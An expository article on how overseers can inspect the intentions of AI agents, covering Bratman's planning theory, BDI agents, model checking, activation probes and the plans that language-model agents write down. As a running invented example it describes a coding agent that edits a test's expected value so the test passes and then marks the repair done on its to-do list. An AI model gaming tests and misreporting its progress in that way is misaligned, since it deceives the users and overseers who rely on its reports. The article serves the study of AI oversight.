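# Inspecting the intentions of AI agents that combine fast policies with stored plans

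## What an explicit intention is and what counts as inspecting one

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and takes an action. Examples include warehouse robots, game-playing programs and the language-model systems that write software. Many of these agents choose actions in two ways. A learned component turns the current situation directly into an action, and the agent also keeps a plan that later decisions can draw on. People who build or oversee such agents want to know what an agent is about to do and for what purpose, and the plan seems the natural place to look. How much they can learn from it depends on what kind of thing the plan is and how it connects to the agent's behaviour.

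A *policy* is a function that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The notation π(a | s) means the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. For an agent that can move up, down, left or right on a grid, the policy gives four probabilities for each state. A *fast policy* is a learned policy that produces its action directly, without writing out or searching over a plan. A *stored plan* is a representation of future steps or subgoals that the agent keeps and can use in later decisions. A plan that the agent uses once and discards does not count as stored.

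Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass. (A test is a short program that runs software and compares its output with the expected output.) The agent first writes in a plan file that it will repair the function that adds up an invoice. Then it changes the expected total in the test, so the test passes but the function is still wrong. The agent may have intended to repair the function and then dropped that intention, or it may never have had the intention and the plan was just text. To tell these cases apart, we need an account of what having an intention requires beyond having a sentence about the future in a file.

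### Intentions as parts of plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) developed a planning theory of intention, which treats intentions as elements of partial plans of action. The older approach explains intention through desire and belief. For example, a woman raises her arm with the intention of signalling for a cab if she wants to signal for one and believes that raising her arm will do it, and if the movement is related to that desire and belief in the right way. Bratman starts from intentions for the future, such as an intention to fly home on Sunday, and asks why people have them. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons. Deliberation takes time and other resources, so it helps to settle some matters before the moment of action. People also need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves.

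Intentions, unlike desires, have to fit together into one plan that the person could carry out if her beliefs were true. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, gives the example of someone who wants to play basketball and finish a paper today but knows there is no time for both. She can rationally have both desires, but it would be irrational for her to intend to do both. Strengthening a desire does not turn it into an intention either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains that on Bratman's view even a predominant desire need not involve the commitment to act that an intention does. Because of this commitment, an intention controls conduct when the time comes, the person tends to keep it without reopening the question, and she uses it as a starting point for reasoning about means.

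Bratman illustrates this with a trip to the airport. He intends to fly to San Francisco on Sunday evening, but his plan is partial. It does not yet cover how to get from the hotel to the airport, so he has a problem to solve. He could take a limousine in the afternoon, but he already plans to meet an old friend then, so he rules it out without weighing its merits. He then compares the two remaining options, a cab or a bus after the meeting, on speed, convenience and cost. His existing plans determine which options he needs to consider, an effect Bratman calls a "filter of admissibility." If he decides to take a cab at six, he will normally at least try to take one when he sees that it is six.

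Plans could not serve this purpose if people constantly reconsidered them, so people keep their intentions by default. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than she expected, though she can afford them. If she deliberated again, she might now favour the concert. But deliberating again takes time and effort, and her other arrangements may depend on the evening at the theatre. Bratman therefore holds that a person can reasonably act on an intention she would have given up if she had reconsidered it. Donald Davidson had compared an intention for the future to an interim report on what seems desirable at present, and Bratman objects that the comparison hides this resistance to change.

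AI researchers adopted the theory early, and software built on it is still in use. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) sketches an agent design in which a "compatibility filter" removes options that conflict with existing plans, while a "filter override" lists conditions under which the agent considers a conflicting option anyway. If the override is too sensitive, the plans no longer save any deliberation, and if it is not sensitive enough, the agent carries on through changes that should have stopped it. So a departure from a plan does not by itself prove that the agent never had the plan. In the invented case, something that happened after the file was written and before the edit could have led the agent to reconsider the plan.

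Bratman and colleagues distinguish the plans an agent has adopted from the recipes in its plan library, which are in effect beliefs about which actions would achieve which goals. Bratman also distinguishes a plan as an abstract structure, roughly a partial function from circumstances to actions, from the state of having such a plan. A text file is a plan in the abstract sense whatever the agent goes on to do. But an *explicit intention* is a stored representation of a goal or plan that the agent is committed to and that guides its later actions. Since Bratman describes commitment by its effects on reasoning and conduct, an inspector can look for those effects in a program without first deciding whether the program has a mind.

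Not all philosophers accept that intentions are stored states. Some who follow Elizabeth Anscombe hold that intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it, so a person who intends to visit the zoo next Thursday is, in a thin sense, already visiting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for this view. A man who means to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn is no longer on that route, and it is hard to explain what his walking aims at without mentioning an intention separate from the walking. Philosophers have also long disputed whether rationality really requires consistent intentions. An inspector can leave that question open, since the practical issue is whether a given agent has states that play these roles.

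### Goals that an observer attributes

People also attribute goals to an agent from its behaviour alone, which is often useful. If a program always ends up at the exit of a maze, saying that it is trying to reach the exit helps predict what it will do in the next maze. Researchers have quantified this practice by comparing an agent's actions with those of an optimal policy for a candidate goal, by measuring how well a supposed goal predicts the behaviour, and by using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from demonstrations the reward that the demonstrator seems to pursue. An *attributed* goal summarises behaviour, and it can be accurate even if the agent stores nothing that represents the goal.

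In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) encountered the limits of attribution in a very simple setting. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, move one square at a time through small grids towards a goal square. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the agent fetched the key it needed every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of its runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of them passing a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

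An observer could reasonably conclude that this agent has a second goal, collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues conjecture instead that during training the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction in the prompt does not always suppress this association. The trajectories alone are not enough to choose between the two descriptions.

Inferring an agent's goal from its behavior has two more general problems. An agent may fail because it lacks ability, which can look like having no goal. It may also behave well, or fail a safety test, because doing so serves some other goal, so the observer attributes the wrong one. Arghal and colleagues examined the first problem by reconstructing a rough map of the grid from the model's internal state. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Many of the agent's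 errors therefore look like sensible moves based on an imprecise map, which nobody could have established from the moves alone.

### Learning with and without a model

Fast policies mostly come from training, and one common kind is reinforcement learning. The agent receives a description of the world's state, takes an action, and gets a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, the training procedure adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe the two main varieties of agent. A *model-based* agent has a representation of how the world responds to actions, which it has either learned or received from its designers. It can use this model to work out what would follow from an action before taking it, often by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible continuations inside the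 model. A *model-free* agent learns by trial and error without such a model. After training, its policy stays fixed, and choosing an action amounts to looking one up.

The two methods are less distinct than their names suggest. Programs that combine them go back at least to 1990, and both kinds of training leave the agent with a policy. Model-based planning also doesn't imply a stored plan. If a program searches afresh before every move and then discards the result, it plans a great deal, but an inspector who looked between moves would find no plan to read. In Bratman's terms, such a program has settled nothing, because it reconsiders everything at every step.

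Ashton and Franklin, who also argue that a model-free agent can act intentionally, liken model-free agents to "System 1" and model-based agents to "System 2", labels that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous. By his definitions, System 1 works automatically and quickly, with little effort, while System 2 directs attention to effortful mental work such as complex computations. Güss and Powell (2026) collected these definitions and many rival ones in *Old Wine in a New Bottle*. Earlier researchers had used the terms automatic and controlled processing, or heuristic and analytic processing, and Güss and Powell conclude that the various pairs describe much the same thing.

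It is unclear whether fast and slow thinking are a real division in the human mind. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) disputes the assumption that the fast system cannot produce certain answers. In one standard problem, people choose a tray to draw from and win a prize if they draw a red marble. One tray has 1 red marble in 10, and the other has 9 in 100. Many people choose the larger tray because it holds more red marbles. The traditional explanation is that people need slow deliberation to see that 10% beats 9%. De Neys reviewed the evidence on logical, moral and cooperative decisions and found no solid basis for claiming that particular answers require deliberation. In one analysis he cites, which pooled experiments that limited people's opportunity to deliberate, cooperative choices increased by an average of 3.1%.

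De Neys also finds no good explanation of how a person switches from one mode to the other. If slow thinking starts only when something has gone wrong, some process has to notice the problem first. Ashton and Franklin report earlier critics' argument that this process would already have to be analytic. De Neys keeps the distinction but proposes a revised version of it.

Other critics doubt that the supposed features of each system occur together. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, a forum post, repeats an example from the psychologists Melnikoff and Bargh. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Almost everyone first thinks that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. No known manipulation makes people start from a different wrong answer, so the response is uncontrollable, yet it occurs only in someone who intends to solve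 the problem. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* accepts that some criticisms hold against some theories but calls the criticisms overstated. It defends a version in which fast autonomous processes supply default responses.

Ashton and Franklin draw what seems to be the sensible conclusion for AI, that psychology gives no scientific standing to a program with two systems, but that an engineer, unlike a psychologist, can build two separate components. "Fast policy" and "stored plan" name such components and imply no theory of the human mind. Both of De Neys's doubts still have counterparts in machines. A fast policy may be able to produce behaviour that looks planned, so an inspector should not assume that such behaviour came from the plan. And in any agent with both components, something has to determine when the policy uses the plan and when it acts without it.

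### Probes and interventions

An agent's plan, if it has one, may also exist only as *activations*, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 activations at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Nobody can read a plan from these numbers by eye, so researchers train a *probe*, a small model that predicts some fact, such as the next planned action, from the activations.

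Arghal and colleagues trained a probe on 3,000 runs through their grids. It predicted the model's next ten moves from activations recorded just before the model began its written reasoning and just after it finished. The probe had to predict all ten moves at once so that it could not use its early guesses to fill in the later ones. On 300 further runs, the best version got the next move right 66.5% of the time from the activations after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. From the activations before reasoning, it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Random guessing is a lenient standard because a path across a grid often repeats the same move several times. The researchers also checked that the probe was not solving the maze by itself, by confirming that larger probes did not do consistently better.

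A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the agent uses it. Testing that requires an *intervention*, a deliberate change to a plan, a text or activations, made to see whether behaviour changes with it. In a preliminary experiment, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations using versions of the grid in which they had moved the agent or the goal. The model's choice of action shifted only when they changed all layers at once, and only at the tokens that described the grid or at the one just before the action. Changing a single layer at the kind of position where their probes had read the plan had no effect. The result leaves open whether the model relies on that information in a more distributed form, and Arghal and colleagues describe the causal link as an open challenge.

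### Four questions for any place of storage

Because finding a readable plan is not enough to inspect an agent's intention, an inspector has to find out four things about each place where a plan might be.

1. Does the agent hold a plan there? There has to be a representation of future steps or subgoals that lasts beyond the moment of its formation. A fresh search at every move fails this condition, and so does a goal that exists only in an observer's description.
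2. Can an inspector read it? Some stored plans are in ordinary language or in a documented format. Others need a probe, and the reading is then only as good as the probe.
3. Does it control what the agent does? Here the inspector has to intervene, and a mere change in behaviour is not quite enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a person who intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, becomes nervous because of this intention, and shakes from nerves. The intention caused the shaking without guiding it. Likewise, if someone rewrites a line of a plan file and the agent then does something different, the file had an influence. If the agent does what the new line describes, there is much better reason to think that the file guides it.
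4. Does it leave out anything that matters? An agent might pursue a second goal that it keeps somewhere else. Even a complete list of intentions can omit what an overseer most wants to know. The same encyclopedia entry describes a man who is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. He poisons the household intentionally, although poisoning anyone was no part of what he intended.

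Bratman gives a milder example of the gap between what someone intends and what they do intentionally. A player aims at two targets in two linked video games, knowing that the machines make it impossible to hit both. If he hits one by skill, he has hit it intentionally. But Bratman argues that he cannot have intended to hit it, because by symmetry he would also have intended to hit the other, and he knew he could not do both. An accurate record of his intentions would list trying to hit each target, but not hitting either one. A plan will therefore sometimes have no entry for a result the agent brought about deliberately.

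In the invented case of the edited test, the agent's intention might have been found in any of these places:

- a task list or goal record that the software around the language model keeps as structured data
- the plan file
- the reasoning text that the model wrote before it opened the test
- the trained policy, which may have come out of training that rewarded passing tests
- the model's activations in the moments before the edit
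- a description of those activations in ordinary sentences, produced by a second language model trained for the purpose
- the sequence of commands and edits, from which an observer could attribute a goal

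## Agents that hold their intentions as data structures

Some agents keep their intentions in a data structure that a programmer can print while the agent is running. Most of these are *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents, whose designers took the idea from Bratman's theory of plans. A BDI agent stores all three as ordinary data. Its beliefs are statements about the world, for instance that a certain parcel is at the depot. Its desires are objectives it might pursue, some of which may conflict, and its intentions are the courses of action it has adopted.

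*Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) described an early system of this kind, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which controlled a mobile robot. PRS represented its beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly, so it could reason about them, and so could a person with access to its memory. Many later systems descended from it. In 1996 Anand Rao condensed the main features of PRS into AgentSpeak, a small logic-based programming language that programmers now mostly use through an interpreter named Jason.

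Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, use air traffic control to show why an agent might store its intentions. Their example is a program that decides the order in which arriving aircraft land. The wind can change while the program is still calculating, so constant reconsideration is as impractical for it as for Bratman's planners. The program therefore keeps its latest decision, which is its intention, and reconsiders it only after significant changes. A program can fit a BDI description without keeping beliefs, desires and intentions in separate data structures, but Rao and Georgeff recommend separate structures because they help the system communicate with people and should make it easier to verify.

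### The interpreter's cycle

A BDI agent does not usually invent plans as it runs. Its programmer writes a *plan library*, in which each plan has a trigger (the event that calls for it), a context condition (what the agent must believe for the plan to be usable) and a body (the steps). The interpreter, which is the program that runs the agent, then repeats a cycle:

1. An event arrives. It can come from outside, like a new order, or from inside, when a running plan reaches a step that is itself a goal.
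2. The interpreter finds the plans whose trigger matches the event and keeps those whose context condition agrees with the agent's beliefs. These are the applicable plans.
3. A selection function chooses one of them, and the agent thereby adopts it.
4. The interpreter pushes the adopted plan onto an *intention stack*. An outside event starts a new stack, while a plan for a subgoal goes on top of the plan that needed it. An agent can have several stacks at once.
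5. The interpreter executes one step of the plan at the top of one stack.
6. It removes intentions that have succeeded or become impossible, and starts again.

Rao and Georgeff first state this cycle for an ideal agent that draws every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no computer can do in general. PRS and its successor dMARS therefore limit beliefs to simple facts about the current state of the world. They hold each intention on the kind of stack that programming languages use to track nested procedure calls.

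### Reading a stack

Suppose a delivery robot has these two plans in its library, written in the style of AgentSpeak:

```
P1:  +!deliver(P, H) : road_open(H)
        <- !fetch(P); drive_to(H); put_down(P).

P2:  +!fetch(P) : at(P, L)
        <- drive_to(L); open_locker(P); grasp(P).
```

The first line of P1 means "when the agent acquires the goal of delivering parcel P to house H, and it believes that the road to H is open". The steps follow the arrow. An exclamation mark before a step makes it a subgoal, and the interpreter has to find another plan for it. Capital letters are variables.

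A dispatcher now gives the robot the goal deliver(parcel7, house12). The robot believes that the road is open and that parcel 7 is at the depot. In the first cycle the interpreter adopts P1 and executes its first step, which creates the subgoal of fetching the parcel. In the second it puts P2 on top and drives to the depot, and in the third it opens the locker. After these three steps the stack looks like this:

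```
top      P2  fetch(parcel7)
             next: grasp(parcel7)
bottom   P1  deliver(parcel7, house12)
             waiting for: fetch(parcel7)
             then: drive_to(house12), put_down(parcel7)
```

An inspector can find out why the robot is reaching into a locker by reading down the stack. The robot is about to grasp parcel 7 because grasping is the next step in fetching it, and it is fetching the parcel to deliver it to house 12. The delivery is the bottom entry in the stack. The reason for it is the dispatcher's order, which the inspector can find in the event log.

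The stack also controls what the agent does next. If someone replaces parcel7 with parcel8 in the top entry, the interpreter will issue the command grasp(parcel8). This follows from how the interpreter works, whereas an inspector would need experiments to establish that a plan in a text file controls what an agent does.

It is harder to read from the stack why the agent is using one plan rather than another, because the stack contains only the result of the selection function's choice. Some of the agent's priorities may not appear in its goals either. Rao and Georgeff describe OASIS, an air-traffic system with one agent for each arriving aircraft, which they were testing on live radar data at Sydney airport. An aircraft can often meet its landing time in several ways, such as flying low at full speed, but the programmers gave the aircraft agents only the most fuel-efficient trajectories.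 Saving fuel therefore shaped the agents' choices, although no agent needed an intention to save fuel. To discover this priority, an inspector would have to notice which plans were missing from the library.

Plan libraries are fairly easy for people to work with. Rao and Georgeff report that changing the pilots' tactics in an air-combat simulation took two months when they were written as FORTRAN rules, and less than a day after the team replaced the rules with plans. This is the developers' own account of one project, and it concerns editing plans more than auditing them.

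### When an agent may drop an intention

If the locker is jammed, the robot cannot grasp the parcel. In AgentSpeak, a failed step normally makes the plan fail, and if the library has no plan for handling the failure, the interpreter discards the whole intention, including the delivery. Other designs would keep trying. To interpret a stack, an inspector therefore has to know how readily the agent gives up the plans on it.

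Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave the first influential formal answer in 1990. In *Intention is choice with commitment* they characterise commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop its goals. The central notion is a *persistent goal*. An agent has p as a persistent goal if it believes that p is now false, wants p to become true, and will go on wanting this until it believes that p is true or that p will never be true. A version of the definition also allows the agent to stop when its reason q for having the goal no longer holds. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, write it in a form slightly different from the original:

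```
PGOAL(x, p, q)  =  BEL(x, ¬p)  ∧  GOAL(x, ◇p)
                   ∧  UNTIL( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q),
                             GOAL(x, ◇p) )
```

Here x is the agent, and BEL and GOAL stand for what it believes and wants. ◇p means that p will be true at some point, and □¬p means that p is false from now on. UNTIL(A, B) means that B stays true until A becomes true.

An intention to perform an action is a persistent goal of a special kind. The agent must want to have done the action while believing throughout that it was doing it:

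```
INTEND(x, a, q)  =  PGOAL(x, DONE(x, [UNTIL(DONE(x, a),
                                     BEL(x, DOING(x, a)))]? ; a), q)
```

The part in square brackets is a condition that must hold when action a begins, and it excludes accidents. If the parcel fell off the robot and landed on the right doorstep, the goal of getting it there would be satisfied, but the robot would not have carried out an intention to put it there.

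Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as a basic notion instead of defining it through beliefs and goals. They can then describe agents that differ only in how they hold on to an intention. Their axioms share one form:

```
INTEND(inevitable ◇φ)  →  inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ)  U  X )
```

"Inevitable" means on every possible future, and "optional" means on at least one. U means "until" and also allows the intention to last forever. The three commitment strategies differ in the condition X that releases the agent:

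| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until | X |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | BEL(φ) |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes that success is possible | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) |

If the locker is jammed for good, a blindly committed robot keeps trying to deliver the parcel. A single-minded robot may give up once it stops believing that the delivery can succeed, and an open-minded one may also give up because the dispatcher has cancelled the order. Single-minded commitment is close to Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, but the formulas differ when the agent is unsure. If the robot does not know whether the road is open, it does not believe that the delivery is impossible, so it keeps its persistent goal. But it does not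 believe that the delivery is possible either, so a single-minded robot may give up.

The program that orders the landings in OASIS is single-minded, meaning that it keeps its schedule until it believes that all the aircraft have landed or stops believing that the next one can make its assigned time. If the wind changes but every landing time is still achievable, the program does not recalculate, even though classical decision theory would require it to.

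Rao and Georgeff also prove that a blindly committed agent will either keep its intention forever or come to believe that it has succeeded. A further axiom rules out keeping an intention forever, so the agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded. That belief could be false, so to prove that the agent succeeds, they also assume that its beliefs are correct, which they acknowledge is often hard for real agents to satisfy. They also point out that the proof doesn't use the assumption that the agent acts on its intentions. A later theorem covers single-minded agents that perform only intended actions and do not lose relevant beliefs while doing so.

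The logic also allows behaviour that no intention describes. One axiom requires an agent to attempt any basic action it intends, but doesn't stop the agent from doing other things. An agent also doesn't have to intend the known side effects of its plan, as with the man who pumped poisoned water. The robot's stack can therefore be entirely accurate and have no entry for the flower bed the robot will drive over.

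### Proving properties of an agent's intentions

*Model checking* covers all the runs of a program, whereas reading one stack shows an inspector only one moment in one run. The checker starts from the initial state, generates every state that can follow, and tests whether a stated property holds. If it finds a run that violates the property, it reports that run as a counterexample.

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues built a model checker for BDI agents on top of a common layer that can support several BDI programming languages. The checker runs the actual agent program, so nobody has to write a simplified copy for the proof. The properties it checks can refer to time and also to the agent's beliefs and intentions, because the checker can look those up in the agent's data.

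For the delivery robot, we might want to prove that it never sets off for the house before it has believed that it is holding the parcel:

```
¬DOES(drive_to(house12))  U  BEL(holding(parcel7))
```

The library above does not have this property. A checker would find a run in which the arm reports that the grasping movement has finished, but the gripper's sensor never reports a parcel. P2 then counts as complete, and the robot drives off with nothing in its gripper. The programmer can fix this by ending P2 with the test step ?holding(P), which fails if the agent does not have that belief. The property then holds in every run that starts with the two-plan stack.

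But the proof depends on a description of the world, because Rao and Georgeff make verification conditional on knowing how the environment changes. The checker needs a specification of which sensor readings can arrive, and the safest choice is to allow every combination at any time. With three yes-or-no readings, there are 8 combinations in each cycle and more than a billion sequences over ten cycles. Checkers save work by skipping states they have already visited, but engineers often also exclude sequences they consider impossible, such as those that put a parcel in two places at once. If an excluded sequence does happen, the proof does not apply to it.

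To prove that the robot will eventually either deliver the parcel or drop the intention, we also have to assume that the action grasp(P) always ends and reports success or failure. Otherwise the robot might wait at the locker forever.

Even a proof without such gaps doesn't show that the agent's beliefs are true. The repaired robot sets off only once it believes it holds the parcel, but a faulty sensor can give it that belief when the gripper is empty. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues therefore try to prove that the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs. They leave it to other methods, such as testing and simulation, to establish whether the sensors are accurate and the movements work. This division suits an agent whose decisions are made in a small symbolic program, but the proof alone doesn't show that the robot is safe.

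### Adding fast solvers and written rules

A handwritten plan library covers only situations that its programmers foresaw. To handle others, a system can find its own plans, quickly when it has relevant experience and slowly otherwise. *Fast and Slow Planning* (Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, built on an architecture named SOFAI, for "Slow and Fast AI". One of its fast solvers reuses a plan from a closely similar earlier problem. Another, Plansformer, is a language model trained on planning problems and their solutions, and about 90% of the plans it generates are valid. The slow solvers are conventional planners that search for a sequence of actions.

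A controller decides which plan to use. A fast solver always runs first and returns a plan with a confidence score. If the score is high enough and the system has enough experience (at least 20 units by default), the controller accepts the plan, provided that it passes a validity check. Otherwise the controller estimates whether a slow planner would do enough better to justify the extra time. Raising a setting between 0 and 1, normally 0.6, makes the controller more likely to use the slow planner. An inspector can read this system's switching rule and its thresholds, whereas De Neys found that psychologists lack a good account of how people switch between fast and slow thinking.

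Plansformer outputs a whole plan instead of an action, so it is not a fast policy in the strict sense. An inspector therefore has a plan to read whichever solver produced it. The system's memory records which kind of solver it used, how correct the solution was and how long it took. An inspector should still compare the plan with the original task, because the default settings count a plan as acceptable if it achieves half of the goals. The confidence score is calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its output, and it does not show why Plansformer preferred this plan to another valid one.

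In *APIA*, Meyer and Inclezan (2021) add written rules about what an agent is permitted or obliged to do. They call these rules "policies", but they are unrelated to the function π. An APIA agent stores each plan, or "activity", as a list of numbered steps with the goal they achieve. It also records which goal is active and how far it has got in the current activity. Some activities are in its memory from the start, and it can compute others when it needs them.

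The agent checks the steps of an activity against the rules before committing to it. An activity is *strongly compliant* if the rules permit every action in it and the agent meets all its obligations. It is *weakly compliant* if the rules do not mention some action but forbid none, and *non-compliant* if they forbid an action or the agent neglects an obligation. Suppose the delivery robot's rules permit public roads, forbid crossing a school playground and do not mention private courtyards. A route along the road is strongly compliant, a route through a courtyard is weakly compliant, and a route across the playground is non-compliant. The person in charge of the agent sets the level it must reach. One setting makes the agent prefer strongly compliant activities and accept weakly compliant ones only if there are no strongly compliant ones.

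The agent can also be allowed to disregard a rule. It then has to perform a special action, such as ignore_neg_permitted(a) for a forbidden action a, at the same time as the action itself, so the exception is visible in the plan. But Meyer and Inclezan count all past actions as compliant so that an agent that once had no acceptable option can still look for compliant plans afterwards. An inspector has to check the agent's history of actions for earlier violations, because its current compliance status doesn't show them.

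### Where the stack ends

All these methods treat an action such as grasp(parcel7) as a single unit. In many modern robots, a neural network carries out the action by turning camera images directly into arm movements. The interpreter issues the command and then receives a report of success or failure.

Suppose engineers have trained two such networks. One lifts the parcel gently, and the other has learned to finish sooner by pushing the neighbouring parcels aside and gripping hard enough to dent the box. Both report success. The robot's stack is the same with either network, and the proof that it will not set off before believing that it holds the parcel still applies. APIA's rules also fail to distinguish the networks if those rules mention only the action of grasping. Training has led the networks to favour different things, and no entry in the agent's beliefs, goals or intentions describes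 that difference.

A programmer could divide the action into smaller steps, such as approaching the parcel, closing the gripper and lifting. The stack would then show more, and a rule could limit the gripping force. But if a network still carries out each step, the stack won't show how it does so. An engineer could read the code of a handwritten controller, whereas the network has only its trained weights and activations. An inspector can edit the stack to make the robot grasp a different parcel, but cannot learn from the stack how hard the robot will grip.

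The problem can also arise on the input side. If another network processes the camera image and adds the belief at(parcel7, depot), the inspector can read the belief and see which plan it made applicable. But the stored belief does not show what in the image led the network to report parcel 7, or whether the network would report the same for any brown box.

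## Plans that language-model agents write down

A language model receives text and produces text. Programmers turn one into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software, called the *scaffold*, that calls the model repeatedly. The scaffold builds each input from standing instructions, the user's request and a record of what has happened. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the next input. In a common version of this loop, ReAct, the model writes a little reasoning before each action.

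A language-model agent can write its plan in ordinary English, so an inspector can read it without knowing AgentSpeak. But the link between plan and action is much weaker than in a BDI agent, because a ReAct scaffold only adds the plan to the model's input text. The model may then follow the plan, follow part of it, or act as it would have without the plan.

### Where an agent keeps its plan

Developers often supply the plan themselves in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that open every input. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) report in *From Plan to Action* that the system prompts of the software-repair agents SWE-agent, Trae agent and OpenHands contain much the same plan. The agent should find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and validate the change with tests.

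Other plans come from the agent. A plan that the model writes while working stays in the conversation history, at least for a while. A scaffold can also offer a to-do list whose entries the model marks as done, or let the agent save a plan file next to the code. Some agents write plans to a long-term memory that lasts into the next session.

Wherever a plan is stored, it can affect an action only if the plan, or something derived from it, is in the input to the model call that produces the action. Suppose the invented coding agent with the invoice bug writes a plan to a file: find the function that adds up an invoice, repair it and run the tests. The plan is now in both the file and the history, which contains the command that wrote the file. For the next few calls, the model receives the copy in the history. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its *context window*),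 and source files and error messages soon fill it. The scaffold then has to shorten the history by deleting old messages or having a model summarise them.

If the summary reduces the plan to "make the failing test pass", the agent can follow the summary by changing the expected total in the test, which was never part of the plan. The file on disk is intact, but it has no further influence unless the agent reopens it or the scaffold inserts it into an input. An inspector who reads only the file sees a plan that the model no longer had when it edited the test. To find out what the model was working from, the inspector needs the exact input to the call that produced the edit.

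### A slow planner and a fast talker

A stored plan can also be out of date because one module acts while another is still updating the plan. *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) describes such a design from Google DeepMind. A slow module, the Reasoner, looks up information, makes plans, forms beliefs about the user and writes the results to memory. A fast module, the Talker, converses with the user. It usually replies using the latest belief in memory, without waiting for the Reasoner to finish a newer one.

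In one example, a sleep coach uses Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash for both its fast module, the Talker, and its slow module, the Reasoner. The memory contains a structured record of the user's main sleep problem, goals, habits and obstacles. It also records the current phase of the coaching (understanding the user, setting goals or planning). The Talker waits for the Reasoner only when the recorded phase is planning, so an inspector can tell from the record when the Talker will defer to the Reasoner.

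In one sample conversation, the user complains of noise and light in the bedroom and asks for a plan. Because the recorded phase is still "understanding", the Talker does not wait for the Reasoner and writes its own plan, which recommends blackout curtains against outside noise. The user then asks for something more step-by-step, the phase changes to "planning", and from then on the Reasoner makes the plan and the Talker copies it out. An inspector who looked at the memory during the first request would have found no plan, although the user was about to receive one. During the second request, the stored plan determined the whole reply. Christakopoulou and colleagues present sample conversations but no measurements, so it is unclear how often the Talker gives a plan that is not in the memory.

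### Goal graphs

In *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, Leung, Shen and Ye (2026) favour storing goals in a directed graph. Each node is a goal, and the edges show which other goals have to come first. In the video game Minecraft, for example, crafting a diamond axe requires diamonds and sticks. Mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, the pickaxe requires iron ingots, and the ingots require iron ore, a furnace and fuel. A language model built a graph of such dependencies from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files.

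In Bratman's terms, this graph is a library of recipes and contains no intentions. When a user gives the agent a goal, the scaffold retrieves the relevant part of the graph and adds it to the model's input as text, and the model uses it to write an ordered plan. In the loosest designs, the model can depart from the graph. In the strictest, the scaffold rejects any proposed action whose prerequisites have not been met, which restores some of the control that a BDI interpreter has.

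The graph greatly increased agents' success rates in Minecraft. On the hardest tasks, which involved diamond items, agents using the model Llama 3.2-Vision succeeded in 66.1% of runs with the graph and in none with any rival method. Agents using Gemma 3 succeeded in 31.7% of runs with the graph and in 11.5% with the best rival method. But these results come from one game with thoroughly documented recipes. Leung and colleagues also sketch graphs for software, medicine and manufacturing, but nobody has tested them.

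A graph can show that one goal depends on another, but the model itself usually judges whether the earlier goal has been achieved. Leung and colleagues consider wrongly marking a goal "achieved" the most dangerous failure of such a system, because the record of the agent's progress then looks clean and coherent. For important goals, they recommend using evidence from the environment instead of the model's judgment. To-do lists have the same weakness. The invented coding agent could tick off "repair the function" after changing the expected total in the test instead, and its list would still be complete and in order. Checking whether the function's code had changed would expose the problem.

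### The argument for goals in plain language

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) make a philosophical case for agents that keep their goals as readable text. What they call a *language agent* repeatedly calls a language model to perform various cognitive tasks and pursues goals that people specify in natural language. It functions as though it had beliefs and desires and made plans to satisfy them, so we can predict its behaviour the way we predict each other's. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents are easier to align with their developers' intentions, and that their rise significantly lowers the probability of a catastrophic loss of control over advanced AI.

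Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents help with three known difficulties:

- *reward misspecification*, where the reward used in training fails to capture what the developers want
- *goal misgeneralization*, where a system learns a goal that agrees with the intended one during training and differs from it elsewhere
- *uninterpretability*, where nobody can tell from a network's numbers what it is pursuing

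A developer can write "repair the function that adds up the invoice" instead of expressing that goal as a reward or hoping that the agent infers it, and anyone can read the written goal later.
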